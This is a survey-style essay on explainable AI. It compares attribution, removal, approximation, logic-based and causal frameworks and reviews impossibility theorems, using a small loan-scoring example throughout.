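Defenders of these methods can admit that the explanations are partly false but deny that this prevents understanding. Scientists routinely use deliberate falsehoods, called *idealisations*. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for both and is more accurate, but students still learn much about gases from the simpler law. One model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would obscure the long-run benefit of returning favours. LIME arguably does something similar when it replaces a huge formula with a short one and sets minor influences to zero.

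The comparison works only if users know where the simplification stops being accurate. Physicists know roughly when the gas law becomes unreliable, but LIME's users often get no such guidance. The narrow LIME fit for the refused applicant gave zeros for history and debt, which are accurate for someone considering a single change. But changing both would get the applicant the loan, so it would be badly misleading to read these zeros like the physicist's zero for molecular attraction, as a sign that both can safely be ignored.

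Users need to know a method's error rates: how often it names an input that the model ignores, and how often it misses one that the model uses. A scientific claim gains support when it passes a test that it would probably have failed if it were false, and the most popular XAI methods come with no such test. The researchers who built LIME later took a step in this direction with *anchors*, rules that hold with some minimum probability near the case being explained. In the loan model, "no clean history, therefore refused" would be a perfect anchor, because nobody without a clean history scores above 64. The rule covers four of the eight kinds of applicant, and the bank can report both its precision and its coverage.

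It is therefore wrong to dismiss all post-hoc methods as rationalisation, but the criticism is fair for any particular explanation whose accuracy and range nobody has checked. Explanations for applicants must also meet a higher standard than explanations for people studying the model. If a bank says it refused an applicant because of low income, low income must actually have driven the decision, however instructive a simpler story might be.

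### Are neural networks already explainable?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are explainable and that XAI researchers have been trying to solve the wrong problem. They consider four established accounts of scientific explanation. In Hempel's, an explanation deduces an event from laws and particular facts. In a more recent one, an explanation describes the parts of a mechanism and what they do. None of the four limits how complex an explanation can be, so a deduction from a million premises could still be an explanation on Hempel's account.

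Their example is a neural network that grades breast density in mammograms, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. Its makers trained it on 41,479 images, and in clinical use it agreed with experts 90% of the time across four grades. To explain one grade, someone would list the numbers that make up the image, all the weights in the network's eighteen layers, and the rule that the network picks the most probable grade, and then show that the grade follows from these by arithmetic.

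Nobody could understand such an explanation, and Erasmus and colleagues see this as the real difficulty. They use *interpretation* to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number. If we care only about positive inputs, we can say more simply that the output equals the input. This new explanation is local, but it is exactly right for positive inputs.

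Páez replies that the claim that networks are explainable is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always write down a true account. One of his reasons for calling it false is that many different settings of a network's weights can predict equally well, so nobody can verify which setting produced a given output. This seems wrong for anyone who has the model, since they can read its weights from the file even if other weights would predict equally well. The point does apply to an applicant or a regulator without access to the model.

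Another of his reasons is better: Hempel required laws to be general, and one network's weights are just a long list of particular facts. The arithmetic for the mammogram is therefore not an explanation in Hempel's sense, though it might still be one in Woodward's, because it shows what the output would be for any other image. But Erasmus and colleagues choose not to rely on Woodward's account, because they think it makes whether something is explainable depend partly on whether the explanation is satisfying.

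Both sides agree that users lack understanding and would not gain it from a printout of the weights. Much of their dispute is about whether to call the printout an explanation. The word still matters when someone has promised or demanded an "explanation" without saying what kind. If Erasmus and colleagues are right, a company could keep that promise by providing a file that no one can understand.

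### Must a scientific explanation be testable?

Scientists often want to use a model to learn about the world and care less about the model itself. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) therefore distinguish a narrow kind of XAI, which explains how a model works, from a broad kind, which can also explain the patterns in the world that the model has learned. They describe physicists who wanted to know whether a neural network had discovered certain physical quantities. When the physicists added those quantities to the training data, the network's performance hardly improved. When they removed all information about them, its performance collapsed. This was strong evidence of what the network had learned, but not of how it had learned or stored it.

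Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to show why prediction alone is not enough. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed by experiment that lemons cured scurvy, and the British navy later gave its sailors a daily ration. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century, and nobody knew why until vitamin C was identified. Suppliers had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, all of which made it much less effective. Boge and Mosig have a similar concern about AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins very well but does not show how they fold.

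They conclude that XAI can help to explain such phenomena if researchers treat its outputs like other scientific explanations and make them testable. Mosig's group has tried to apply this in its medical work. Ruhr University Bochum's *How artificial intelligence can explain its decisions* (2022) describes a system based on falsifiable hypotheses, which an experiment could show to be false. For example, if a heat map marks one region of a tissue image, the hypothesis might be that the region contains a tumour, and a laboratory could check this.

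The philosopher Juan Durán is more pessimistic and concludes that no current XAI approach provides a scientific explanation, according to *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*. The paper disagrees with him and leaves each science to decide which methods are useful to it.

Testability seems a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough, because false explanations are testable too. The test also has to fit the claim. For example, a bank needs repayment records, not more runs of its model, to learn whether people with clean histories repay their loans more often.

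### Four paradigms

Some of these disagreements may be built into the methods. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis* examines the papers that introduced well-known methods to identify their assumptions about whether a correct explanation exists (ontology) and how people could come to know it (epistemology). It sorts the methods into four groups, which it calls paradigms in Kuhn's sense.

| Paradigm | Does a correct explanation exist? | How can people know it? | Examples |
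|---|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | Yes, independently of us | Completely, by examining the model | plain gradient, SmoothGrad |
| Contemporary realist | Yes, independently of us | Only from some standpoint or for some task | LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals |
| Interpretive | Only in human minds | By its fit with human understanding | layer-wise relevance propagation, concept bottleneck models |
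| Postmodern | Not by itself, only in relation to something else | By comparison | integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a network's output back through its layers to give each pixel a share of that output. It counts as interpretive because it was defended mostly by showing how sensible the resulting pictures looked. Concept bottleneck models make their predictions through concepts people chose in advance. DeepLIFT, like integrated gradients, explains how an output differs from the output for a reference input.

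If the classification is right, a small technical change can alter what an explanation is supposed to be. The plain gradient and integrated gradients use the same derivatives but fall at opposite ends of the table. Comparisons between methods may also be unfair or even meaningless. For example, a critic who faults DeepLIFT for missing the one true explanation of an output applies a standard its developers never accepted. According to the analysis, users should choose methods whose assumptions match those of their own field. Medical researchers, who assume that diseases exist regardless of what people think, should be wary of a method justified only by its fit with human expectations.

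The paradigms are less distinct than their labels suggest. According to the analysis itself, a method can straddle two paradigms, and later work may justify it on different grounds from the original paper. The line between SHAP and integrated gradients is especially doubtful. SHAP counts as realist partly because it takes its reference from the training data, while integrated gradients let the user choose. But a bank using SHAP must also choose which applicants to compare someone with, and in the loan model that choice changed the result. The two methods also agreed exactly when given the same reference applicant, and methods from incompatible paradigms should not be so easy to compare.

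### One definition or one theory?

A common theory of XAI does not require a single definition of explanation, which seems out of reach. Boge and Mosig point out that even one phenomenon may have several explanations, and that one XAI method can contribute to several kinds of explanation. Physics has one theory of motion even though a train's speed depends on what it is measured against. The theory gives the speed relative to the platform or to another train and converts between them. A theory of XAI could likewise determine which answers are correct once its user has specified the target, the contrast and the reference case.

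The rival accounts overlap enough to make a unified theory plausible. In Miller's account, contrastive explanations cite differences that would have changed the outcome. Páez draws on philosophers who equate understanding with the ability to make correct what-if inferences, although he doubts that such inferences must always be strictly true. Both accounts depend largely on facts about what would happen if something were different, which are also central to Woodward's account. This gives some support to the proposal to base XAI on causal models. The theory would also need a psychological part, because a fact that helps an engineer understand the model may mean nothing to an applicant.

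The interpretive view is harder to fit into a common theory. Take again the applicant whose postcode alone lowered their score, although low income would seem the more convincing reason. "Low income" is correct if fit with human understanding makes an explanation correct, but it is false on Woodward's account. Specifying the target, contrast and reference case does not resolve this conflict, because it concerns the same answer to the same question. A common theory would have to count fit with human expectations only as plausibility, and methods justified by that fit alone would need other evidence that they are right about the model.

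## Is there a theory that unifies the methods?

Several theories unify some of the methods, but none unifies them all. The narrowest cover only methods that divide a score among inputs, and the broadest are meant to define what an explanation of an AI system is. Each theory reduces its methods to one mathematical object, and that object determines which methods fit.

### One number for each input

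Shortly before they introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, reported that several methods shared one form, and took this as a sign of common principles. A year later Lundberg and Lee named this form *additive feature attribution*. In symbols, the explanation is

*g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φ_M *z*_M,

where each *z* is 1 if an input is present and 0 if it is absent. The five methods that share this form with LIME are DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three older methods based on Shapley values.

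The theory predicts that any method in the class that departs from Shapley values must break local accuracy or consistency for some model. This follows because all six methods satisfy missingness, and only Shapley values satisfy all three properties together. The equally weighted LIME fit to the loan model, for example, breaks local accuracy because it gives the reference applicant 91 points when the bank gives 100.

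What the theory leaves open is the meaning of "absent". Suppose that a model gives 100 points to applicants with steady income and 0 to everyone else. The bank also records who has a permanent contract, which the model ignores. Half of the applicants have both and half have neither. An applicant with both scores 50 points above the average, and there are two ways to divide those 50 points:

- Fill in an absent input from a randomly chosen applicant, whatever the other inputs are. Income gets 50 points and the contract gets 0.
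- Fill in an absent input from applicants who match this one on the inputs that are present. Income and contract get 25 points each, because anyone who knows about the contract can infer the income.

Both answers satisfy all three conditions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two ways of filling in missing inputs agree only when the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in the second way, then assume independence to simplify the calculation, which reduces it to the first. The SHAP software also uses the first by default. A user who reads the paper and then runs the software may therefore misinterpret the numbers.

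The additive form also excludes many explanations. Plain gradients do not add up to the output, and a counterfactual or a rule is not a list of contributions.

### Removing inputs

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, start from what many methods do, which is to take inputs away and see what happens. They show that three choices specify such a method:

1. *How to remove inputs.* This choice gives a function *F*(*x*, *S*), the model's output for case *x* when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. The result must not depend on the values of the removed inputs.
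2. *Which behaviour to examine.* It could be the output for one case, the error on that case, or the average error over a whole dataset.
3. *How to summarise the effects.* A method might remove each input alone, add each input alone, or average over all orders as Shapley values do.

The framework covers 26 methods, including LIME, SHAP, shuffling one input at a time, and Occlusion, which blanks out one part of an image at a time. It fits both local and global methods because the second choice may concern a single output or a whole dataset.

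Each of the three choices can change the answer for the loan model. Changing the first, how to remove inputs, by replacing the reference applicant with the average applicant raised income's share of the gap from 40% to 57%. The third choice alone produced the different attributions for the refused applicant compared with the reference applicant (24, 0, 0; then 24, 36, 36; then 24, 18, 18). The second choice has the largest effect. If the bank examines the decision instead of the score, income's Shapley value falls to zero, because the 24 points that steady income adds never turn a refusal into an approval at a threshold of 70. History and debt then get half the credit each.

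Since the choices are independent, they can be combined freely, and many combinations matched no existing method. Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new. Methods are easy to generate this way, so their number is little evidence that anyone needs them. The framework also has consequences that experiments can check. For instance, methods whose removal rules are nearly equivalent should give similar explanations. In a test on census data, where the model predicted who earned more than $50,000, two rules that filled in missing inputs from other people's records gave almost identical results. A rule that used fixed default values gave very different ones.

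A more useful consequence concerns a common test of explanations, which deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's error grows. The tester also has to choose how to delete inputs, so methods that made the same choice should score better. Covert and colleagues checked this on 100 images of handwritten digits. They compared an explanation that had replaced missing pixels with zeros to one that had used a second network, trained to cope with missing pixels. When the test used zeros, the first explanation scored 10.3 and the second 4.4, where higher is better. When the test used the second network, they scored 0.5 and 3.2, so a developer could reverse the ranking by changing only the test.

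The framework also shows where a method fails to do what its users may assume. Some image methods remove a region by blurring it, but a large object such as a mountain is still visible after blurring. LIME for tables replaces a value with one that differs from the original, so the replacement still carries some information about it.

Covert and colleagues go further and argue that the best removal rule is to fill in absent inputs from cases that match on the rest. They say only this rule is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and that it measures the information each input carries. As in the dispute about shuffling, the rule suits a scientist studying applicants better than someone who wants to know what the bank's model relied on, because it gave 25 points to a contract the model never used.

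Gradient methods remain outside, because they change inputs slightly without removing them.

### Approximating the model near one case

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, bring removal methods and gradient methods together. They treat an explanation as a simple model *g* that imitates the black box *f* in some neighbourhood of the case *x*:

*g*\* = the *g* in class *G* that minimises the average of ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*, ξ) over random changes ξ.

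Here *G* is a class of interpretable models, in practice linear ones. The distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood, and ℓ measures how badly *g* approximates *f*. Han and colleagues prove that eight methods have this form.

| Method | Altered cases | What the linear model must match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the case with vanishingly small noise added | slope of the model |
| SmoothGrad | the case with larger noise added | slope |
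| C-LIME, a LIME for continuous inputs | the same as SmoothGrad | output |
| Gradient times input | the case scaled down very slightly | slope |
| Integrated gradients | the case scaled by every factor from 0 to 1 | slope |
| LIME | the case with random inputs switched off, weighted by closeness | output |
| Kernel SHAP | the same, with Shapley weights | output |
| Occlusion | the case with one input switched off | output |

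The proof for gradient methods uses the fact that the mean of a set of numbers is the single number closest to them in squared error. A linear model has one constant slope for each input, while the black box's slopes vary. The constant that best matches those slopes is their average, which SmoothGrad and integrated gradients compute.

The framework also explains why LIME gave two answers for the refused applicant. The wide fit gave 24, 18 and 18, and the narrow fit gave 24, 0 and 0, because each is the best linear approximation of the model within its own neighbourhood.

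A "no free lunch" theorem generalises the point. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any model in *G* can achieve over all possible inputs. However good an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least *d*. This is because every explanation in *G* has, by definition, an error of at least *d* on some input, and a neighbourhood can include that input.

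For the loan model, *d* is 9 points. The four applicants without steady income score 40, 40, 40 and 76. In any linear model, the scores of the applicant with neither a clean history nor low debt and the applicant with both must add up to the same total as the other two scores. The real totals are 116 and 80, a difference of 36. A linear model's errors on these four applicants must therefore total at least 36 points, so at least one error is 9 or more. The wide LIME fit reaches this limit, since it misses every applicant's score by exactly 9 points. The narrow fit is exact for six of the eight kinds of applicant and misses the other two, the only kinds the bank approves, by 36 points.

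The theorem rules out a universally best explanation but doesn't show how to choose a neighbourhood. Han and colleagues propose choosing by a rule called *model recovery*: if the black box is a simple model of the kind used for explanations, the method should return that model. For the score that gives two points for each year in a job, the plain gradient passes because it returns the coefficient 2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero fail because they return 40 for someone with twenty years' service. Han and colleagues found the same difference between the two methods when they explained a linear regression predicting life expectancy in different countries. They recommend SmoothGrad, plain gradients or C-LIME for continuous data, and LIME, Kernel SHAP or Occlusion for yes-or-no data. None of the eight methods passes for inputs with several discrete values.

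This rule is a reasonable check for bugs but a weak way to choose a method. In the earlier example, 40 is correct if the person asks how much their twenty years contributed, and 2 is correct if they ask what another year would add, so the rule favours one question over another. Han and colleagues themselves point out that a small change to the loss would let integrated gradients satisfy it. The rule also applies only when the black box is already simple, but people mostly need explanations for complex models. In the loan example, where every input is yes or no, the rule permits LIME, Kernel SHAP and Occlusion. For the refused applicant's repayment history, Occlusion gives 0, Kernel SHAP gives 18, and LIME can give any value in between.

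The framework is more useful for predicting how methods will perform on tests. Han and colleagues removed the inputs that each method ranked as unimportant and checked that the output barely changed. When they replaced those inputs with zeros, the methods that switch inputs off or scale them did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. This agrees with Covert and colleagues' results on images of digits, and together the two findings are the strongest evidence that these frameworks do more than reorganise known methods. Both findings follow closely from how the methods work, so they are not very surprising, but they are useful because some researchers rank methods on a single test.

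Even an explanation that closely imitates a model near one case may reveal nothing about other cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves this for gradients. If the model could be any polynomial, its value and gradient at one applicant are compatible with any pattern of approvals and refusals for other applicants. If the model's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly, the explanation does narrow the possibilities. A user therefore needs to know something about the model as well as its explanation.

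Some popular methods do not fit the approximation framework at all. They include DeepLIFT, which belongs to Lundberg and Lee's additive class, and Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from a network's internal signals. Sarpong and Commey try to include such methods by asking five questions about an attribution:

- What does it mean for an input to be absent?
- With what reference does the method compare the case?
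- Along what path does it move from one to the other?
- Which altered cases count as local?
- What quantity does it pass back through the network, and by what rule?

Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT answer the last question. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they offer researchers a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Their survey is broader than the earlier frameworks but less unified, because different methods answer different questions and no single formula generates all the methods. The survey does not cover counterfactuals, concept-based methods or mechanistic interpretability.

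### Definitions for the whole field

Other researchers start by defining "explanation". In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) define it as a process of describing facts so that a person can better understand something related to them. The facts could be a network's weights or gradients, for instance. An *interpretation* then assigns meaning to the description. For example, "the gradient is large at these pixels" is an explanation, and "the network recognises the chicken by its beak" is an interpretation of it.

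The distinction helps to locate errors. For example, an applicant who reads the Shapley values as advice to find a steady job has a correct explanation but misinterprets it. Sokol and Flach emphasise the audience. They define explainability as reasoning about transparent insights into a system, using background knowledge, to produce understanding in particular people. Both definitions require so little that they apply to nearly every method. We can't use either to predict that LIME and SHAP will disagree about a given applicant, or to choose between them.

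Definitions based on category theory are more formal. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes things through the maps between them and how those maps combine. In this approach, a model is a map from inputs to outputs, and an explainable system also produces sentences in a formal language with fixed rules for their meaning. This makes it possible to state exactly when two explanations in different vocabularies are equivalent. For example, a translation can replace "clean history and low debt" with "sound borrower" throughout and leave the truth of every sentence unchanged. But the sentences can still be false, so the formalism needs a further condition to make an explanation faithful, and another to make it useful to a loan applicant.

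Logic-based explanations are faithful to the model by construction. A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other inputs are, but no longer does so if any fact is removed. A computer proves this guarantee, whereas LIME relies on a sample. The decision to refuse the applicant has two such reasons: "high debt" and "no clean history", the rule that was a perfect anchor.

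Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals are closely connected, because any change that reverses a decision must alter at least one fact in every sufficient reason. A reason left intact would still guarantee the old decision. The refused applicant therefore has to change both history and debt, which is the same counterfactual that the search for the smallest change found. An approved applicant has only one minimal sufficient reason, a clean history together with low debt, so losing either one is enough for a refusal. Income appears in no minimal sufficient reason for any of the eight kinds of applicant, so it never affects the bank's decision.

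This does unify two kinds of explanation, and anyone can check the results, but it has drawbacks. A sufficient reason must hold "whatever the other inputs are", even for impossible people such as the pregnant men in the dispute about shuffling, so it may be longer than any real case requires. A sufficient reason for an image label could include thousands of pixels. It also guarantees only the decision, and doesn't show how many points each input was worth.

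### Is explainable AI causal inquiry?

Amir-Hossein Karimi makes the most ambitious proposal, in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*. He argues that the field lacks consensus because it has neglected the one thing that could settle its disputes, a causal model of the system in question. His formal object is the *structural causal model*, which has four parts:

- variables that the model accounts for, such as an applicant's income and debt;
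- background variables that it takes as given;
- an equation for each variable in the first group, which calculates it from its direct causes and the background;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

Suppose people in some town have low debt if they have a steady income or if their family helps them. One applicant has a clean repayment history but neither steady income nor low debt, scores 40 and is refused a loan. We can work out whether a steady income would have got them the loan in three steps. First, we infer the background from what happened. This applicant has high debt, so their family did not help. Second, we set income to "steady" and leave the background unchanged. Third, we recalculate everything that depends on income. The applicant would have had low debt, scored 100 and got the loan.

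Karimi sorts the field's questions into six types. Two concern the data (what explains their distribution, and what factors generate them), two concern the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work), and two concern a decision (why the model made it, and why it would differ for another input). He offers a *sufficiency* theorem, that the true structural causal model is enough to answer all six accurately and completely, given standard assumptions such as no hidden common causes. He also offers a *necessity* theorem, that any model that differs from the true one, in an equation or in the background distribution, must fail on at least one of the six.

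Sufficiency is largely built into the definitions. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model's predictions, so anyone who has that model can supply accurate answers. The proof also uses a substantial result from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which shows that such a model determines what we would observe, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case had things been different. But that result was already known, and it does not show that these are the answers people want from an explanation.

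Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology. He compares his ideal to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which researchers can approximate but rarely have. The comparison does not quite work, because statisticians define a predictor's error rate without mentioning the Bayes classifier, and then prove that no predictor has a lower error rate than it does. A similar theorem for XAI would show that causal models do best by an independent standard, such as how well people can predict or correct a system.

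Necessity has a similar problem. Karimi assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. The theorem follows at once, because a wrong model must then answer at least one question differently from the true one. The theorem also concerns all six questions together, while an applicant usually asks only one. Someone who believed that steady income was worth 20 points instead of 24 would have a false model of the bank, but they would still be right about every applicant's approval or refusal and about every change that would reverse it. Karimi accepts, more modestly and more convincingly than in the theorem, that partial models are valuable in practice and that the causal detail required depends on the person's purpose.

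The proposal also blurs two causal models. One describes the world, in which a job may lead to lower debt, and the other describes the network, in which inputs lead to a score. Karimi distinguishes them in a footnote, and elsewhere assigns questions about data to the world and questions about mechanisms to the network. But both theorems refer to a single true model that generated the data. In his proof of necessity, he also warns that hidden common causes and reversed causation may mislead someone who studies how a network turns inputs into outputs. These problems are serious for someone who has only records of past cases, but they do not arise for a bank that can run its own model on any input.

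The two models can give opposite answers. For the applicant with a clean history, the bank's model alone implies that steady income would have raised the score only to 64, still a refusal, because it holds debt fixed. Combining it with a model of the world gives a score of 100. Both answers are correct, so an explanation should specify whether it describes the bank's formula, as the first does, or the applicant's prospects, as the second does.

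The practical difficulties also differ. The bank already has the exact causal model of its network in the file of weights, but nobody can understand it. To address this, Karimi looks to causal abstraction, which groups a network's many small parts into fewer variables that people can follow. A causal model of the world, by contrast, is hard to find. Records that link steady income to low debt cannot by themselves show whether jobs reduce debts or debts make people lose their jobs.

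Karimi's argument is strongest when the applicant wants advice. Ordinary counterfactual explanations are computed as if people could change one input without affecting the others. In his example, getting more education also makes a person older and may raise their salary. Advice that ignores these effects may be impossible to follow or may not change the decision, and nobody can correct it by studying the bank's model more closely.

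### Theories of methods or of explanation?

The additive, removal and approximation frameworks are each a theory of one family of methods. The families overlap, but none contains another. LIME and Kernel SHAP belong to all three. Of the three, DeepLIFT belongs only to the additive family, shuffling only to the removal family, and the plain gradient only to the approximation family. Each framework does part of what a theory should do for its family, because it determines the answer once the user has fixed the settings and shows why other settings give a different answer.

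The causal account comes closer to a theory of explanation, because it specifies what would make an answer true. It also connects with the narrower frameworks, because many attributions summarize the effects of interventions on the network, such as replacing an applicant's income with a reference value and running the model again. Filling in an input from matching applicants instead depends on which facts about applicants tend to occur together in the world, so an input that the model ignores can receive credit.

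None of these accounts determines which true statements a person will understand. Han and colleagues represent human preferences only through the class *G* of interpretable models, and acknowledge that it is unclear which models belong in it. They used linear models because the existing methods do. They suggest user studies, which could test whether a loan applicant learns more from three coefficients, a rule or a counterfactual.

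## What has been proved about the limits of explanation?

Researchers have proved that several popular kinds of explanation are not enough to answer the questions people use them for. Most of the proofs rest on the idea that if two models behave differently but get the same explanation, someone who sees only the explanation cannot tell which model it describes.

### Attribution and guesswork

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test, in which someone uses the numbers to answer a yes-or-no question about a model. They might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score, or whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

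The theorem applies to methods with two properties, and SHAP and integrated gradients have both:

- *Completeness.* The numbers add up to the whole gap between this case's output and the baseline's, which is the condition that SHAP calls local accuracy.
- *Linearity.* If a model is the sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. When each simpler model uses only one input, SHAP and integrated gradients give each input exactly what its own part adds relative to the baseline.

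The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It covers every rule for turning attributions into answers, including rules that involve chance. For questions about how the model behaves near the case, a rule's probability of correctly answering "yes" and its probability of correctly answering "no", each for the least favourable model, add up to at most 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves.

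Two models with a single input show why. Let *f*(*x*) = 2*x* and *g*(*x*) = 6*x* − 4*x*², with a baseline of 0. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 at *x* = 1, so any complete method must give *x* = 1 an attribution of 2 in both. But if *x* increases to 1.1, *f* rises to 2.2 and *g* falls to 1.76. Somebody who infers from the attribution of 2 that raising *x* would increase the output is right about *f* and wrong about *g*. Somebody who makes that inference 70% of the time is right with probability 0.7 for *f* and 0.3 for *g*, which again add up to 1.

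The general proof extends this trick by keeping a model's behaviour the same near the case and changing it further away until the attribution takes any chosen value. Linearity allows this to be done for each input separately, and the class of models must be rich enough to contain the altered versions. Even an attribution of zero doesn't show that an input has no local effect. The model 4*x* − 4*x*² outputs 0 at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, so the attribution at *x* = 1 is zero, although the output is falling steeply there.

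The theorem doesn't rule out several inferences. SHAP still shows how the gap between this case and the baseline divides among the inputs, as it is defined to do. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so one can recover it from the attribution. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and for very small changes it gives the right answers, 2 for *f* and −2 for *g*. For larger changes, one can run the model again with the new inputs. A bank, for example, can add 1,000 euros to an applicant's income and see whether the result improves. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this kind of brute force can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients.

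The theorem is also about the worst models in a class. If a bank has built its model so that more income never lowers a score, it has ruled out *g*, and the only remaining question is whether more income raises the score or leaves it unchanged. But Bilodeau and colleagues report that their result also applies to neural networks trained on real data, so the problem isn't limited to contrived formulas.

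### When is an explanation informative?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation reveals anything about a model that its output had not already revealed. Their definition compares two sets of functions:

1. Start with every function that the model could be, given what the recipient already knows.
2. Keep the functions that give the observed output for this case.
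3. Of those, keep the functions that would also get the same explanation.

If the third step removes nothing, the explanation is *trivial*. "Your score is 40 because the model gave you 40" is perfectly faithful and also trivial. Removing a few functions isn't enough either. An explanation is *informative* only if the set left after the third step is less flexible than the set left after the second. Günther and colleagues measure flexibility by *Rademacher complexity*:

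*R*ₙ(*F*) = the average, over random cases and labels, of the largest value of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) for any *f* in *F*.

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are randomly drawn cases, and each σᵢ is a label of +1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss. The value is high if the set nearly always contains a function that matches the random labels. An informative explanation therefore rules out some patterns of decisions about other people.

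| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Nearby counterfactual | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited, or the function's steepness is limited and the counterfactual's score is known |

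The proof for gradients takes the function that best matches the random labels and bends it in a tiny region around the applicant until it has the required slope. The other cases almost certainly lie outside that region, so the bent function matches their labels just as well. Limiting the function's steepness doesn't prevent this unless its slope must also change slowly. The gradient can fail even for functions that stay very close to a straight line, because it may describe only a small ripple.

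SHAP draws on scores from much more of the input space, so its failure is less obvious. But with 20 inputs, the 20 SHAP values place only 20 conditions on more than a million averages. A deep tree can fit the other cases with tiny leaves and arrange its remaining outputs to satisfy those conditions. SHAP's failure extends even to models that add up a separate contribution from each input, where it recovers every contribution exactly. An applicant could learn exactly how being 32 affected their score without learning how being 33 would affect it.

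An explanation that is "not informative" under this definition can still provide some information, though. If a rule correctly predicts refusal for 99% of the applicants it covers, a loan officer who knows this can be fairly confident that the next such applicant will be refused. The rule still counts as uninformative because a deep tree could place the exceptions wherever the test cases happen to fall. Anyone who knows an applicant's score can also work out the average score of all applicants from that applicant's SHAP values. A counterfactual identifies one other application that would succeed, which may be all that an applicant wants to know.

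The negative results also concern continuous inputs, for which two people almost never have identical records. In the loan model, one applicant in eight has exactly the record in the counterfactual, so learning that the bank would approve that record does count as informative.

Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation need only concern one decision. They reply that the methods examine other cases too, and that nobody can judge an algorithm by looking at its explanations one at a time. A more practical reply is that people have to apply explanations to slightly different cases. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She reaches that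 target at 34, when she earns $55,000. But the counterfactual was about a 32-year-old who earned $50,000, so the bank's model may refuse her again.

### Restoring the missing information

One remedy is to know more about the model, as in the last column of the table. Another is to include more information in the explanation. If the slopes are bounded, a gradient becomes informative when it comes with a radius within which it changes only slowly. For trees of any depth, an anchor with no exceptions is informative. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest is also informative, because anyone closer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. Ordinary software finds a nearby counterfactual but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest.

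The explanation cards put this into practice. One example card, based on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger amount, provided that the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The bank can establish this because its model is a decision tree. For a large neural network, it could be much harder to find the conditions under which advice holds and prove that there are no exceptions.

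These remedies count against the claim that informative explanations "only exist for simple functions", because exact anchors and nearest counterfactuals are informative for very complicated functions. A simple function can also get an uninformative explanation, since the gradient of 2*x* reveals little to someone who knows only that the model is differentiable. How informative an explanation is depends on what the recipient already knows about the model as well as on how simple the model is. The paper's current title, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, is therefore more accurate than the earlier one, but the current version still proves the central contrast for gradients.

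### Simplicity and error

Other theorems concern explanations that try to reproduce a whole model. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) measures a model's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation with no errors would itself be a program for the model, so it could not be shorter than the shortest one. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore get some of the model's outputs wrong. The proof makes Rudin's point exact that a perfect explanation would be the model itself.

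The paper argues that the same is true of the average error over the inputs that actually occur. That seems wrong if some inputs never occur. Suppose a model outputs 0 for every positive number and looks up its answers for negative numbers in an enormous random table. If it receives only positive numbers, "the output is 0" is a simple explanation with no error.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the trade-off. They prove that four things cannot go together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can understand, and complete faithfulness. Since nobody has a formula for what people can understand, they use the fact that such an explanation must at least be short. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

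length of the explanation + average log perplexity ≥ average complexity of the correct output, given the input.

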